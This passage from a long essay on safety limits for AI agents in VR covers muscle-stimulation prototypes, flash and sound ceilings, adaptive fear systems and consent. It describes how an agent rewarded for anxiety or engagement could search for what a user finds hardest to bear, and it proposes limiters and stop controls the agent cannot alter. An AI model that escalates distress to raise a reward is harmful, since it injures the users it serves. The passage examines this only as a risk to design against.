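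The evidence for joint limits is stronger. Only the two versions without them produced instructions for anatomically impossible movements, such as turning the wrist 180 degrees to open the window. Even the full system never matched the experts' instructions perfectly. It averaged ten edits per task, so users will encounter errors regularly.

### Twelve people and five wrong instructions

The user study therefore concentrated on what people do when the instructions are wrong. Twelve people with an average age of 25 each attempted six tasks while thinking aloud. For the tilting window, they received correct instructions from the start. For the other five tasks, the researchers inserted an error first:

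- The system misunderstood the lock on a pill bottle and left out the push before the turn.
- It pulled the release lever of a magnetic sweeper before the sweeper had picked up any nails.
- It added meaningless elbow movements to taking a photo.
- It turned the neck instead of the hand that held an avocado tool.
- It shook the left hand when the spray can was in the right.

Participants succeeded in 92% of all 72 trials. Everyone opened the window, and the success rate with forced errors was 90%, or 54 of 60 trials. In 28% of those 54 successes, participants worked around the error without asking the system again. One noticed that the wrong hand was being shaken and copied the motion with the other. In about 65% of the 60 trials, participants recovered by telling the system to think again, after which it gave the correct instructions. In one of the six failures, a pill bottle stayed shut.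 In the other five, participants painted with the spray can but never reported understanding that they had to shake it.

These figures show that young adults can treat EMS as a fallible hint. They do not show how much the hint helped, because there were no trials without stimulation and some people would have opened the bottle anyway. They also provide little evidence about injury. Seven of the 12 participants sometimes let the stimulation run and judged it by the result. One saw that their left hand was only "shifting the paper around". That is a sensible way to discover a harmless mistake, but with a kettle it would reveal the mistake too late to prevent an injury.

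Four participants found a purpose in movements that the researchers had intended as errors. One decided that the meaningless elbow movements were for raising the camera to look through the viewfinder. Another thought they might be for "checking something". Ho and colleagues count this as a way of recovering, and in these tasks it was. But it is also a safety concern, because a person who thinks a wrong movement has a purpose has no reason to stop it. The participants who copied an avatar's mistakes when they were unsure of a sequence behaved similarly.

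The study tested a simplified version of the system. The researchers generated all the instructions in advance, calibrated the electrodes for each person and had participants start in set poses. They switched off the spoken confirmation, and an experimenter listened for voice commands and pressed the corresponding keys. The results therefore don't show how well the confirmation or the voice controls work.

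When the system ran live, it took an average of 23.6 seconds to generate instructions with GPT-4.1. Newer models may be faster, but with any such delay the agent acts on an outdated view of the scene. In 24 seconds, the user could pick up a knife or a child could reach for the window. Software should recheck the user's pose, hands and surroundings immediately before the current flows. Pedro Lopes, who leads the laboratory, describes the system in the University of Chicago's *When AI Meets Muscle* as "a superhero suit" for researchers rather than everyday wear.

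### Human Operator

Human Operator, a much simpler prototype, shows that an agent needs little equipment to move somebody's hand. Students built it in 48 hours at an MIT hackathon in 2026, where it won the Learn track. *What if AI could move your hand?* (Min, 2026) describes demonstrations in which it makes users wave, play notes on a piano and form an "OK" sign.

Human Operator's *We gave AI a body* describes a system in which the user says what they want, a head-mounted camera captures the scene, and Anthropic's Claude, accessed over the internet, chooses a movement. A small circuit board then switches relays that send current to electrodes for the fingers or wrist.

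The published safeguards for Human Operator are limited. *Human Operator* (He, Danry and colleagues) describes the system as a prototype, not a medical device or consumer product, and warns that electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) "can be dangerous if misused". It calls for calibration, caution and informed consent. The installation guide provides a tool for adjusting amplitude, frequency and pulse width by hand, but describes no confirmation step, joint limits or stop control.

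The guide also doesn't make clear who starts a movement. It lists a voice trigger, "Hey Operator", but attributes commands to physical interaction that the camera detects as well. In a separate demonstration, an avoidance response starts when the camera detects a ball. That movement has to happen immediately, so no one can confirm it first.

The relays listed in the guide serve three fingers, which limits the damage because a wrong movement of one finger rarely hurts anyone. The risk of injury will grow if the team takes the next step named in Human Operator's hackathon entry and tries electrodes on other parts of the body.

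### Sharing control and handing it back

Mueller and colleagues brought 24 specialists together for five days to identify the hardest problems in this field. The participants listed 118 challenges and grouped them under technology, design, ethics and users. The list is expert opinion rather than experimental evidence, but it is useful because many of the participants had built devices in this field. The organisers acknowledge that future workshops could include people from physiology, physiotherapy and policy.

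They conclude that researchers have only a limited understanding of how to design these systems safely. Besides strain and burns, they mention unintended reflexes and use in unsuitable places such as a shower. Relying on the machine can also cause harm. For example, someone who lifts with a powered exoskeleton may gradually take on heavier loads, misjudge one and drop it.

Sharing control is difficult because help feels empowering only if it matches what the person would have done. Mueller and colleagues compare shared control to a car that brakes by itself. Most drivers welcome this when a pedestrian steps out, but some would rather not brake for a small animal with another car close behind. Similarly, an exoskeleton might misclassify gently lifting a child as part of a workout and add force. The group wants instruments that measure the user's sense of agency in real time, so that the system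 can adjust its help. Such a measure could improve comfort, but it should not be used to decide whether a movement is permitted, because people can feel in control when they are not.

A system needs a gradual way to hand back control in normal use and a separate way to end the stimulation at once. A patient relearning to walk needs the support to fade over weeks, because a sudden change could cause a fall and permanent support could create dependence. In an emergency, the same patient needs full control immediately.

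Mueller and colleagues generally favour seamless transitions, but they also want users to remain aware of what the system is doing. These aims can conflict. If a contraction begins so smoothly that the user cannot tell whether they or the system started it, they may not realise there is anything to resist. In a headset, where the real arm may be out of sight, a clear signal at the start seems worth some loss of smoothness.

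### Balance stimulation

Balance stimulation, the weak current behind the ears, is also known as galvanic vestibular stimulation. Mueller and colleagues cite games that use the resulting vertigo for fun. *Galvanic Vestibular Stimulation in Latent Space* (2026) lists work on using it in virtual reality to steer people as they walk and to redirect their hands.

Safeguards that may be adequate for moving a finger fail for balance stimulation. Héroux and colleagues' participants could not resist the sway with muscle force, and switching off the current may make the user sway again. The user should therefore stay seated with support throughout, and engineers should test whether fading the current out causes less sway than cutting it. Teslasuit tells users never to put electrodes on their heads, so nobody should improvise balance stimulation with an EMS suit.

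### Which safeguards still work in a headset

Ho and colleagues include several protections besides joint limits. Users can choose "nudge", a medium-strength contraction, or "tactile", a pulse too weak to move the limb, as a preview. The stop commands run in a separate process, so they still work if the movement planner hangs. Users can also cancel the stimulation by moving against it.

These protections depend on the user being calm, attentive and able to speak. No experiment has compared the protections when the user is not, so the table gives my assessment of what happens then.

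| Safeguard | If the user is startled | If the user is immersed | If the user cannot speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken confirmation | No help once the current flows | They may agree without thinking | Nothing starts, which is safe |
| Weak preview pulse | They may miss it or jump | They may take it for part of the scene | Works only with a silent way to refuse |
| Spoken stop in a separate process | They may scream instead of giving the command | They may forget the command | Fails |
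| Moving against the current | A reflex may go either way, or they may freeze | Works once they notice the error | Works if they are strong enough |
| Hardware current limit | Still caps the current | Still caps the current | Still caps the current |

A product can use speech to start a movement, because the user's arm stays still if the microphone misses the confirmation. But the product must not rely on speech alone to end a movement, since a missed stop command leaves the arm moving.

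A user can resist with muscle force without speaking, but the software can misread the user's movements. Ho and colleagues' system continues the electrical stimulation if the joint moves in the expected direction, so it counts a startled jerk in that direction as cooperation. If the joint does not move, the stimulation stops after three seconds, so a user who freezes in fright could receive all three seconds of it.

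A software stop is most reliable when the agent cannot change it. In a control framework that Teslasuit documents, the code that plans the stimulation has no access to the flag that permits it. When an operator clears the flag, the framework stops stimulating every muscle within about 10 milliseconds. However, the suggested emergency button is on a computer screen, which someone wearing a VR headset cannot see, so a supervisor has to press it. If the software hangs, Teslasuit's instructions are to unplug the suit's USB cables, which the supervisor would also have to do.

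The *User Manual* of one commercial EMS device shows the calculation for the hardware current limit. Each channel delivers at most 50 volts, and pulses fill at most 16% of the time, so the effective voltage is at most 50 × √0.16 = 20 volts. Through a standard load of 500 ohms, that drives 40 milliamperes, below the 50 milliamperes that the relevant standard allows. The calculation holds only because the waveform is fixed. The limit also doesn't control where the hand goes, so a current within the limit can still move the hand into a flame.

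### Conditions for allowing a movement

The ghost story should not use EMS, because its users are standing, frightened and unable to see the room, and most of the protections in the table would not work under those conditions. Neither prototype provides evidence that EMS can be safely combined with this kind of immersion.

A reasonable first product would work with a seated user who can see their real hands through clear lenses or passthrough video. The agent would choose from a fixed list of small movements, and only after the user asks for help. Just before the current flows, the limiter would confirm that the hand has clear space around it and is either empty or holding an object approved for that movement.

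The user also needs a way to stop the movement without speaking or thinking. Operators of industrial robots often hold a switch that permits movement only while they press it halfway. The robot stops if they let go or squeeze harder, because a startled person may do either. This kind of switch could control the current directly, if the user holds it in a hand without electrodes. Someone who cannot press a switch could use another control that they have tested, with a trained helper beside them.

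Some uses are too fast for the user to confirm the movement as it happens. Mueller and colleagues describe EMS that makes a person press a camera's shutter button faster than they could react on their own. In such cases, the user has to approve one specific movement in advance, for a limited time, and the limiter must block every other movement.

Before release, testers should measure how long the muscle takes to relax after a user first tries to stop the movement. In some trials, they should play a sudden noise, having warned volunteers that one will come at some point. In others, volunteers should not be allowed to speak. If people cannot stop the movement quickly under those conditions, the agent should not have access to that muscle.

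## Set ceilings on light, sound, touch and fear

Even without muscle stimulation, the ghost-story agent controls a screen a few centimetres from the user's eyes, a pair of headphones and a vest full of motors. International standards set limits for flashing light and loud sound, and a limiter can check the agent's output against them. Designers have much less guidance on sudden brightness and vibration, and fear has no unit of measurement.

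### Flashing light

Flashing lights and bold patterns can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. Jordan and Vanderheiden (2024), in *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*, cite an estimate that one person in 4,000 has the condition. Some people don't know they are at risk, because doctors rarely screen for it. In 1997, a Pokémon cartoon that alternated large red and blue fields at 12 hertz sent 685 Japanese children to hospital, even though the two colours differed little in brightness.

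Such a seizure starts only when a large enough group of neurons in the visual cortex fires in rhythm. A larger flash stimulates more of the cortex, and regular flashing supplies the rhythm. The flash rate also matters. In tests on 170 people with the condition, 3% had an abnormal brain response at three flashes per second, nearly 90% at 16 and 4% at 65.

Of the five main guidelines, the one from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, suits headsets best. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)* defines a flash as a rise in brightness followed by a fall, or the reverse. It gives these thresholds:

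| Property | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Rate | More than three flashes in any one second |
| Area | More than 0.006 steradians within any 10-degree field of view, which is a quarter of that field |
| Contrast | A change of at least 10% of maximum brightness, where the darker image is below 80% of maximum |
| Saturated red | One colour has R/(R + G + B) of at least 0.8, and the two colours differ by more than 0.2 on a standard colour diagram |

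Content fails only if it exceeds both the rate and area thresholds and also exceeds either the contrast or the red threshold. A steradian measures how much of the view something fills, and a circle of 0.006 steradians is about 5 degrees across.

The other four guidelines set the area limit at a quarter of the screen, which made sense for old televisions. On a 20-inch set across the room, 0.006 steradians is about 21% of the picture. In a headset with a 90-degree view, it is 0.3%. Jordan and Vanderheiden estimate that if a quarter of a headset's view flashed at the worst rate and full contrast, everyone with photosensitive epilepsy would respond. The television rule would therefore give headset users with the condition almost no protection.

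Even W3C's area limit is hard to apply in a scene the user can walk through. A round lantern 26 cm wide reaches the limit from three metres away and covers four times that area of the user's view from 1.5 metres. W3C's stricter rule forbids anything from flashing more than three times a second, whatever its size. This rule suits a headset better because the limiter doesn't have to calculate how large each flash looks.

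Jordan and Vanderheiden found no case reports of VR causing a photosensitive seizure, and *Concern of Photosensitive Seizures Evoked by 3D Video Displays or Virtual Reality* (2020), a review, describes the risk of 3D viewing as low even for children with known photosensitive epilepsy. But a headset showing flashes can produce the same abnormal brain responses as the lamp that doctors use for diagnosis. *Frequently asked questions and answers* (2025) concludes that VR content can provoke seizures, though VR itself does not. The reassuring record so far comes from content that people made, and mostly checked, before anyone viewed it, whereas an AI agent could add a strobe light to a scene without anyone checking it first.

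In the most recent expert advice, a panel convened by the Epilepsy Foundation tells designers of games and VR to avoid bright flashing at 10 to 20 hertz, repetitive colour flashes, and stripes of about one to eight cycles per degree of view (Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026, *Visually-provoked seizures*). On wallpaper seen from two metres, those stripes would repeat every 4 mm to 3.5 cm, a pattern an agent could easily choose for a haunted corridor.

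None of the guidelines solves the problem of darkness. They assume a bright screen in a lit room, where a change of 20 candelas per square metre counts as a flash. After ten minutes in a dark virtual cellar, a user's eyes have adapted to the dark, and a smaller change may provoke a response. Jordan and Vanderheiden calculate that simple scaling would lower the threshold to 4.8 for a cinema, but nobody knows how much protection that would provide.

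Developers can screen a finished film for flashes, but not a scene generated as the user watches. The user can also create flashing by swinging their head past a row of bright windows. The limiter therefore has to count changes in the final image, just before display. Each flash consists of two changes, so after three flashes within a second, the limiter can reduce the contrast of the seventh change before the user sees it. Some evidence suggests that filtering works. A Japanese filter that damped flicker above 10 hertz eliminated the abnormal brain responses in all 11 patients tested. Freezing the picture would also stop the flashing, but a frozen view in a headset can cause VR sickness.

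Users cannot enforce these ceilings themselves. W3C points out that a seizure may begin before most people could switch a flash off, and a headset prevents users from following the usual advice to cover one eye with a hand. The thresholds also don't protect everyone, since a few people respond to a single bright flash. *Reflex Epilepsy* reports that about 30% of patients with seizures from video games show no abnormal response to the flashing lamp used for diagnosis. It also lists anxiety and excitement among the possible triggers, so a frightening game could conceivably provoke a seizure even if it passes every flash test.

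### A weekly allowance of sound

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards, treat loud sound as a dose. WHO's *Safe listening devices and systems* gives adults an allowance of 80 decibels for 40 hours a week, and children 75 decibels for the same time. Every extra 3 decibels doubles the sound energy and so halves the safe time. For an adult, the time in hours at level *L* is

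*T* = 40 / 2^((*L* − 80)/3)

| Average level | Adult, per week | Child, per week |
|---|---|---|
| 75 dB | More than 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80 dB | 40 hours | 12.6 hours |
| 90 dB | 4 hours | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 100 dB | 24 minutes | 8 minutes |

The halving is based on the assumption that the same amount of sound energy does the same permanent damage however it is spread over time. ITU's *Safe listening standard* calls this the equal energy principle.

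A limiter can add up sounds of different levels by using physical units. A level of 80 decibels is a pressure of 0.2 pascals. Squaring that and multiplying by 40 hours gives 1.6 Pa²h. Health Policy Watch's *New WHO-ITU Standard Released On “Safe Listening” To Prevent Hearing Loss* reports this as the allowance for adults and 0.51 Pa²h as the allowance for children.

Suppose an hour of the ghost story averages 75 decibels, apart from 60 two-second screams and crashes at 100 decibels. The loud sounds contribute 4 Pa² × 2/60 h = 0.133 Pa²h, and the other 58 minutes contribute only 0.012 Pa²h. The session uses about 9% of an adult's weekly sound allowance and 29% of a child's. Nearly all of that comes from the two minutes of screams and crashes, so turning them down saves far more of the allowance than turning down the quieter sounds.

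ITU's *Safe listening for video gameplay and esports* (2024) extends this approach to games. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, reports in *New Standard Sets Sound Level Guidelines for Video Game Consoles* (2025) that a system must show users their sound dose over a rolling seven days and warn them when it passes 100%. If they don't respond, it must lower the volume to 80 decibels, or 75 in the children's mode. This automatic reduction matters in a headset, where an absorbed player may well ignore a warning. The standard also recommends separate volume controls for different kinds of sound, so that a user could turn down screams and still hear the dialogue.

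A headset can measure only the sound it plays, not the concert the user attended the night before. Unfamiliar headphones may also play the same signal much louder. The dose doesn't measure surprise either. A door that slams at 95 decibels for half a second uses about 0.01% of an adult's weekly sound limit, yet it could make someone leap sideways. So the ghost story needs a separate cap on how far the sound may rise above the level of the previous few seconds, and no standard gives a number for that cap.

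### Brightness jumps and vibrating vests

There is no accepted limit on how suddenly a headset's picture may brighten. The flash rule allows a jump from a black cellar to a white screen because a single change is less than one full flash. *Virtual Reality as a Moderator of Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* advises against sudden visual changes and extremes of brilliance but sets no figure. UL 8400, a North American device standard, addresses flicker and heat reaching the eye, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *New Standard Helps Guide Safe Development of Virtual Reality* (2023). These are hardware hazards, and an agent can still dazzle someone through a headset that meets the standard.

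Jordan and Vanderheiden remark that a rise in brightness spread over 750 milliseconds does not look like a flash. As a starting point, the limiter could stretch any large increase in brightness to at least that long. Lightning would be less dramatic, but users would still hear thunder and see a candle flicker.

Designers of haptic vests have even less guidance. General product-safety rules cover burns, and workplace rules limit vibration from drills and tractor seats over long working days, but there is no accepted limit for a sudden buzz between the shoulder blades. A reasonable substitute is to let each user set the strongest comfortable pulse for each motor before the story starts. The limiter stores those values, caps the length of each pulse and keeps the agent from firing every motor at once. Users should choose low settings while calm, because the same pulse will feel stronger when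 it arrives without warning in the dark.

### What fear does to the body

Fear speeds up a person's heart and breathing and makes them sweat. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and two electrodes can measure this as a slowly changing level with short peaks after particular events. Startle, the reflexive blink and flinch, is quicker than any of these and comes before the person has recognised what they are reacting to.

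Virtual heights reliably cause fear. In *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* (Daugherty, Jacksack and colleagues, 2025), 57 students rode a virtual lift up a skyscraper and walked off the end of a plank about 80 storeys above the street. A slightly warped real plank creaked under their feet. On an anxiety scale from 20 to 80, the men's average rose from 29 to 45 and the women's from 34 to 54. Heart rate and breathing also rose in the 36 people who wore sensors. Students spent less than three minutes in the headset on average.

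Fear can begin well before the frightening event. In *Walk the plank!*, fear ratings were already 4.4 in the lift, then rose to 6.0 at the start of the plank and 6.5 at its end. An agent telling a ghost story could therefore frighten people considerably with a corridor where nothing happens, and a limiter that checks only the ghosts would miss this fear.

Fear also changes how people stand. *The Effects of Virtual Height Exposure on Postural Control and Psychophysiological Stress* put 42 people on an open platform that appeared to rise as high as 40 m. Those with a strong fear of heights stood more rigidly. They had less slow sway but made more small, rapid corrections. The researchers attribute this to relying too heavily on vision for balance. A frightened user who is standing may therefore be less able to recover from a stumble.

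Experiments on horror suggest milder effects. In *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, 100 people did a gambling task in either a threatening or a neutral virtual scene. The threatening scene was rated higher on only three of 14 descriptions: frightening, creepy and surprising. *Watching movies in VR* reports no psychological or physical strain after more than half an hour of scary, funny and sad clips. But those viewers sat still and watched the clips on a screen in a virtual living room, so nothing frightening appeared in the room itself.

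People with the strongest reactions are probably missing from this evidence. Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, advised anyone very afraid of heights not to sign up for their plank experiment, to avoid psychological trauma. They excluded only one of their 160 participants, because of faulty equipment, but participants could stand still for the 20 seconds of each trial rather than walk. At least one of Daugherty and colleagues' students felt too unwell to finish, but that student had supplied only background and personality data, so the plank may not have been the cause. Neither experiment shows how often frightened people ask to stop.

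Much less is known about the hours afterwards. Some people take off a headset and feel for a while that the room or their own hands are not quite real, which psychologists call dissociation. Both plank experiments finished their measurements on the day, so they can't show whether this occurred later, whether anyone slept badly, or whether the fear ended with the session. A developer testing a horror product should ask volunteers that evening and again the next day about unreality, nightmares and images that keep coming back.

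### A spider that adjusts itself

Therapists treat phobias by exposing people to what they fear, in steps they can bear. VR makes it easy to show a virtual spider to someone who fears spiders, but Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger (2024) point out in *Spiders Based on Anxiety* that choosing the right spider for each patient takes time and technical skill. They present a system that changes the spider in response to the patient's bodily reactions.

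The spider has six attributes: how it moves, how much it moves, its distance, its size, its colour and whether it is hairy. Together they allow 486 different spiders. A sensor measures skin conductance, which the software converts to an anxiety level from 0 to 10. The system then changes one attribute by one step, sees what happens to the level and learns which changes bring it closer to a target. This kind of trial and error is called reinforcement learning. The reward is highest when the measured anxiety *a* equals the target *g*, and falls away on both sides along a bell curve, which one can write as

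reward = 2e^(−(*a* − *g*)²/2σ²) − 1

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls. Once in every 20 choices, on average, the system picks at random in order to explore.

*Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoudi-Nejad, Guzdial and Boulanger, 2025) tested it on 22 people without a phobia. Each person spent 280 seconds with the learning system and 280 with one that followed fixed rules, with a 120-second calm scene before each. The target was 3 for part of the time and 7 for the rest. At the higher target, the learning system typically missed by 2.6 points and the fixed-rule system by 4.7 (mean squared errors of 6.8 and 22.3). Participants also found the learning system's spiders more stressful.

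The learning system's advantage may come partly from how the comparison was set up. To keep changes small, the researchers made the rule-based system alter one randomly chosen attribute at a time, which its original design did not do. The learning system also controlled sweating better than it controlled fear. When participants rated their own distress from 0 to 100, their ratings still typically missed the higher target by about 30 points, compared with 39 for the rule-based system.

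The experiment also offers evidence that different people fear different spiders. The researchers sorted each person's most frightening spider into one of eight groups, and people generally reacted more to spiders from their own group than to the others. The grouping method produces part of that result, because the researchers assigned people to groups by their strongest reaction. It is still plausible that fears differ from person to person, which helps explain why an adaptive system can be more frightening than a fixed one.

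### Therapy or terror

Nothing in this loop is specific to therapy. With a target of 3, it makes the spider smaller and moves it away when someone panics, but with a target of 10, it searches for whatever that person finds hardest to bear. If a developer replaces the bell curve with a reward that grows with anxiety, the search doesn't stop at any level. A game company that rewards longer sessions or more shrieks for social media could produce the same result without explicitly programming the system to terrify users.

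Holding fear at a constant level is a problem too. Haj-Ali and colleagues gave people up to 15 turns on the plank, and both anxiety and excitement faded with repetition. Participants also walked further out, and those whose feelings faded fastest tended to take more risk. In therapy this fading is welcome, because the patient is getting used to the spider. But a loop with a fixed target of 7 would make the spider more frightening as the fear faded, so the patient might never feel the fear subside. In a game, the same loop would escalate for as long as the player kept adapting.

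*Feasibility of Combining Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* describes a better arrangement, a treatment in which people who cannot tolerate heights go higher only after they report less fear. Patients crossed a plank at nine levels of a virtual skyscraper, up to 150 m. At each level they looked around for 30 seconds and rated their distress, then rated it again 30 seconds later. The next level unlocked only if the second rating had fallen below 4 or to half the first.

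In randomised trials summarised by Daugherty and colleagues, VR exposure worked about as well as conventional treatment for several anxiety disorders, and clearly better than no active treatment. Those results don't carry over to the ghost story, because a patient arrives with a known fear, and someone decides what comes next and notices when it goes wrong. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues have not yet tested whether their system makes anyone less afraid of spiders, and they say it is not ready for clinics.

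Average benefits in therapy trials can also obscure what happened to patients who dropped out. A patient who takes off the headset at the most frightening moment may end up more afraid than before. Anyone who cites these trials to support a frightening product should check how many patients dropped out and when.

### Who is most at risk

Children need lower ceilings. Their sound allowance is about a third of an adult's, and photosensitivity is most common between ages 8 and 25. *A person-centered continuity pathway for pediatric contrast-enhanced imaging* describes a review of 213 children and teenagers who used VR in clinics, of whom 3.8% (about eight) became more anxious. That rate is low, but staff were present and the purpose was medical care. The safety research on children under 14 covers only short, supervised sessions, so it does not support leaving a ten-year-old alone with a ghost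 that adapts to them.

The available evidence on people with heart disease concerns relaxation. In *Novel Virtual Reality Intervention for Stress Reduction Among Patients*, 20 people with heart disease or at risk of it used a calming program, and their heart rate fell by nearly six beats a minute. This suggests that they can tolerate a headset. A scream in the dark raises the heart rate, and a doctor, not a game developer, should judge whether a particular patient can tolerate that.

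Trauma is the hardest case for an adaptive agent. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues acknowledge that their system could re-traumatise someone, even though it can only alter a virtual spider. A generative agent can produce a car crash, a locked door or a man's footsteps on the stairs. If one of these happens to match a user's worst memory, the user's skin conductance will jump, and an agent seeking high readings will produce more of the same. This can happen even if the user has never told anyone about the memory.

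Many people with panic disorder fear a racing heart, so playing the user's own heartbeat through the headphones, an obvious trick for a horror game, could set off a panic attack. An unseen voice that comments on what the user is doing is a concern for people with psychosis because it closely resembles a common symptom, though this concern is based on reasoning rather than trial data. The cautious default is to keep people with either condition, and anyone with a history of trauma or seizures, out of the frightening version unless a clinician who knows them advises otherwise. A health question at the start will identify only people who know their condition and are willing to disclose it, so the ceilings have to be tolerable for the people it misses.

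### Why heart rate is not enough

A user's heart can pound from terror or from enjoyment. In *Multimodal Assessment of Changes in Physiological Indicators when Presenting a Video Fragment*, a horror film clip aroused strong feelings in most viewers, and many of them rated the feeling as positive. Haj-Ali and colleagues' participants tended to report more excitement on trials where they also reported more anxiety. Heart rate also rises when someone ducks, climbs or walks briskly.

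Heart rate is a poor measure of fear even when fear is clearly present. Daugherty and colleagues found no correlation between the rise in students' heart rates on the plank and the rise in their reported anxiety. With sensor data from so few people, they could have missed a weak link, but probably not a strong one. They also cite a field experiment in which walking down a dimly lit path raised people's heart rates by 17% without making them report more fear of crime.

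Skin conductance is a somewhat better measure than heart rate. In an experiment described in *An Investigation of Various Machine and Deep Learning Techniques*, it distinguished 36 people with a fear of flying from 22 without one, while heart rate did not. But both measure arousal, and sweating doesn't show whether a person wants a more intense experience.

Mistaking a user's distress for delight is the more serious error, because the system then frightens someone who is already in trouble. The opposite error only makes the experience slightly less intense. The system should therefore use body signals only to lower the intensity. It should raise the intensity only after a report from the user, and a calm pulse should not count as a report. The simplest way to enforce this is to send the heart-rate data to the limiter and withhold it from the agent.

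### Ceilings for the ghost story

Fear has no unit of measurement, so the limiter has to cap the content. Before release, testers rate each kind of event from 0 to 10 for how frightening it is. Distant footsteps might get a 2, a figure in the doorway a 5 and an unseen hand on the back a 7. The agent chooses among the rated events and can vary their order, place and dialogue, while the limiter tracks the level. The limiter should also stop the agent from combining events that testers have not tried together.

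| Ceiling | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing | No more than three flashes in any second, at any size | W3C's stricter rule |
| Weekly sound | 1.6 Pa²h for an adult | WHO and ITU |
| Sudden sound | At most 15 dB above the previous five seconds | Guess |
| Brightening | Large changes take at least 750 ms | Adapted from Jordan and Vanderheiden |
| Vest | The user's own maximum, for at most one second | Guess |
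| Frightening events | Nothing above level 6 | Guess |
| Rate of increase | One level per room, after distress falls below 4 or halves | The height treatment |
| Rest | Two minutes of calm after every five | Close to the spider experiment's timing |

The guesses are starting points for testing, and the borrowed figures are not much better supported. For example, the researchers chose their calm periods to let body signals settle, but did not compare two minutes with one or five.

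The cap on events has to be absolute because people get used to being frightened. After three evenings, a player may find level 6 dull, and an agent trying to hold their attention will request level 7. The limiter blocks the request, so the agent has to use a new story rather than a bigger shock. Users can lower their own cap at any time. Whether an adult may raise it, and what they would have to understand first, is a matter of consent.

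The design of the house can enforce how quickly the fear increases. At the end of each room, ordinary software asks the user to rate their distress from 0 to 10, and asks again half a minute later. The door to a more frightening room stays locked until the rating has come down. Meanwhile the user rests in a lit kitchen where, by rule, nothing happens. The agent must not be able to add even a creak there, because users can't rest if they suspect a trap.

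The story stops if the user asks, rates their distress at 8 or more, or doesn't answer the question within ten seconds. A user who doesn't answer may be frozen with fear, though they may also just be enjoying themselves. A very high heart rate triggers a pause and a question. When the story stops, the limiter cancels every event in progress, fades the sound and brings up the real room over about a second, since a sudden switch from a dark cellar to a bright living room would be another shock. If the user is moving towards a wall, the room should appear at once to prevent a collision. The software then suggests sitting down, and the story doesn't resume until the user restarts it.

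## Obtain consent and keep it withdrawable

The fear ceilings leave the user to decide only how much of the ghost story to accept. People usually consent to something that somebody can describe beforehand, as a surgeon can explain where the cut will go and what may go wrong. But the ghost-story agent picks its next event seconds before it happens, so nobody can describe it to the user first.

A user can still agree to limits. If the agent can choose only from a list of events that people have tested and rated, the warning "you may be startled" refers to that list, and the user can look at the worst items on it. Without that restriction, the same warning covers anything a language model can produce. Meaningful consent therefore requires the designer to restrict the agent first, because consent is only as specific as the limits the system enforces.

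### Four kinds of agreement

A single "I agree" at the start would bundle several different agreements. A user can agree to a category of event, such as being startled, or to a limit on intensity, such as nothing above level 4. They can also agree to a single act, such as a ride down the corridor now, or to not being told about something, such as hidden redirection. Agreeing to one of these doesn't imply agreeing to another, and even within a category, someone who loves seeing a figure in a doorway may hate feeling a hand on their back.

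Homayouni and Zytko, in *Consensual XR*, advise designers to start by choosing a definition of consent. One they describe, from work on sexual consent, has five conditions: consent must be freely given, revocable, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Enthusiasm fits a horror story badly, because reluctance can be part of the fun. Specificity is the reason for separating the four kinds of agreement. The remaining conditions become three questions for a tester to ask about each kind:

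| Agreement to | Does it inform the user? | Can they refuse and keep the service? | Can they withdraw during the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A category | Only if they see the strongest example | Yes, if the story works without it | Between events, yes |
| An intensity | Poorly in words, better after a sample | Yes, with a milder story | Yes, by lowering the level |
| A single act | Well, if the question comes just before | Yes, if there is another way to continue | Only if the act outlasts their reaction |
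| Not being told | About the method and its limits, never about the moment | Yes, if there is another way to move around | Only by switching off the method |

A stop control can't help with a half-second door slam, because the slam is over before anyone can ask for it to stop. Only the user's earlier agreement and the cap on the sound protect them. A ride or a muscle contraction lasts long enough to interrupt, and by confirming before muscle stimulation, the user agrees to a single act of this kind.

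People can consent to having something kept from them. Volunteers in a drug trial agree not to be told whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. They know the possibilities and why the secrecy is necessary, and they can usually find out afterwards. Redirected walking can meet similar conditions if users know the method, its purpose and the largest shift the headset will make, and if the headset shows them their real path after the session. The purpose matters most, because consent to being steered away from walls does not cover being steered towards an advertisement.

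Refusal may become the hardest of the three tests to pass. In a paper for the Council of Europe's *Human Rights in Immersive Realities (XR)* (2026), O'Hagan, Goodge and colleagues describe an expectation that AI glasses will become so useful that opting out of them will be as hard as opting out of smartphones is today. Someone who declines gaze tracking might then lose navigation and captions. Designers can reduce the pressure to consent by disabling only the functions that need the refused sensor.

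### What the ethical codes ask for

The philosophers Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger proposed a code of conduct for VR in 2016. Its basic rule is that researchers should not run any experiment they can foresee causing serious or lasting harm. A strict reading would also forbid experiments with unknown risks, which would prevent researchers from discovering those risks. Madary and Metzinger therefore allow careful studies designed to find them.

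"Real Virtuality: A Code of Ethical Conduct" recommends that researchers tell participants explicitly that immersive VR can have lasting effects on behaviour and that some of the risks may be unknown. It cites an experiment in which people allocated more money to retirement after seeing themselves in an aged virtual body. In another, people who had flown through a virtual city like Superman were more likely to help pick up spilled pens than people who had crossed it by helicopter. Neither experiment shows a change that lasted for weeks, and both changes seem benign, but the participants had not asked for them. Researchers can give the warning without revealing which effect they are looking for, and games developers have even less reason to leave it out.

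Madary and Metzinger also note that VR lacks a clear point of entry, like a website's, where users can be asked for consent. A headset user might switch from a game to the street outside and then to a family gathering far away, and forget that the system is still collecting data under an agreement made in the game. They suggest a small symbol that stays visible during data collection. A headset could use a similar symbol to show that redirection is on, without revealing each shift.

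They regard a false sense of agency as a violation of the user's autonomy. They call it unacceptable when someone creates it for gain but allow for well-meant nudges. That exception seems too generous for a commercial product, because a company can describe almost any steering as well meant, and users who don't know about it cannot object.

Realism makes consent harder. In 2020, Mel Slater and colleagues examined the ethics of realism in virtual and augmented reality, including the possibility that people will struggle to tell virtual events from real ones. People accept a great deal in a game because they know it is a game, so their consent weakens as they become less aware of that.

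### Is it wrong in VR if it is wrong in reality?

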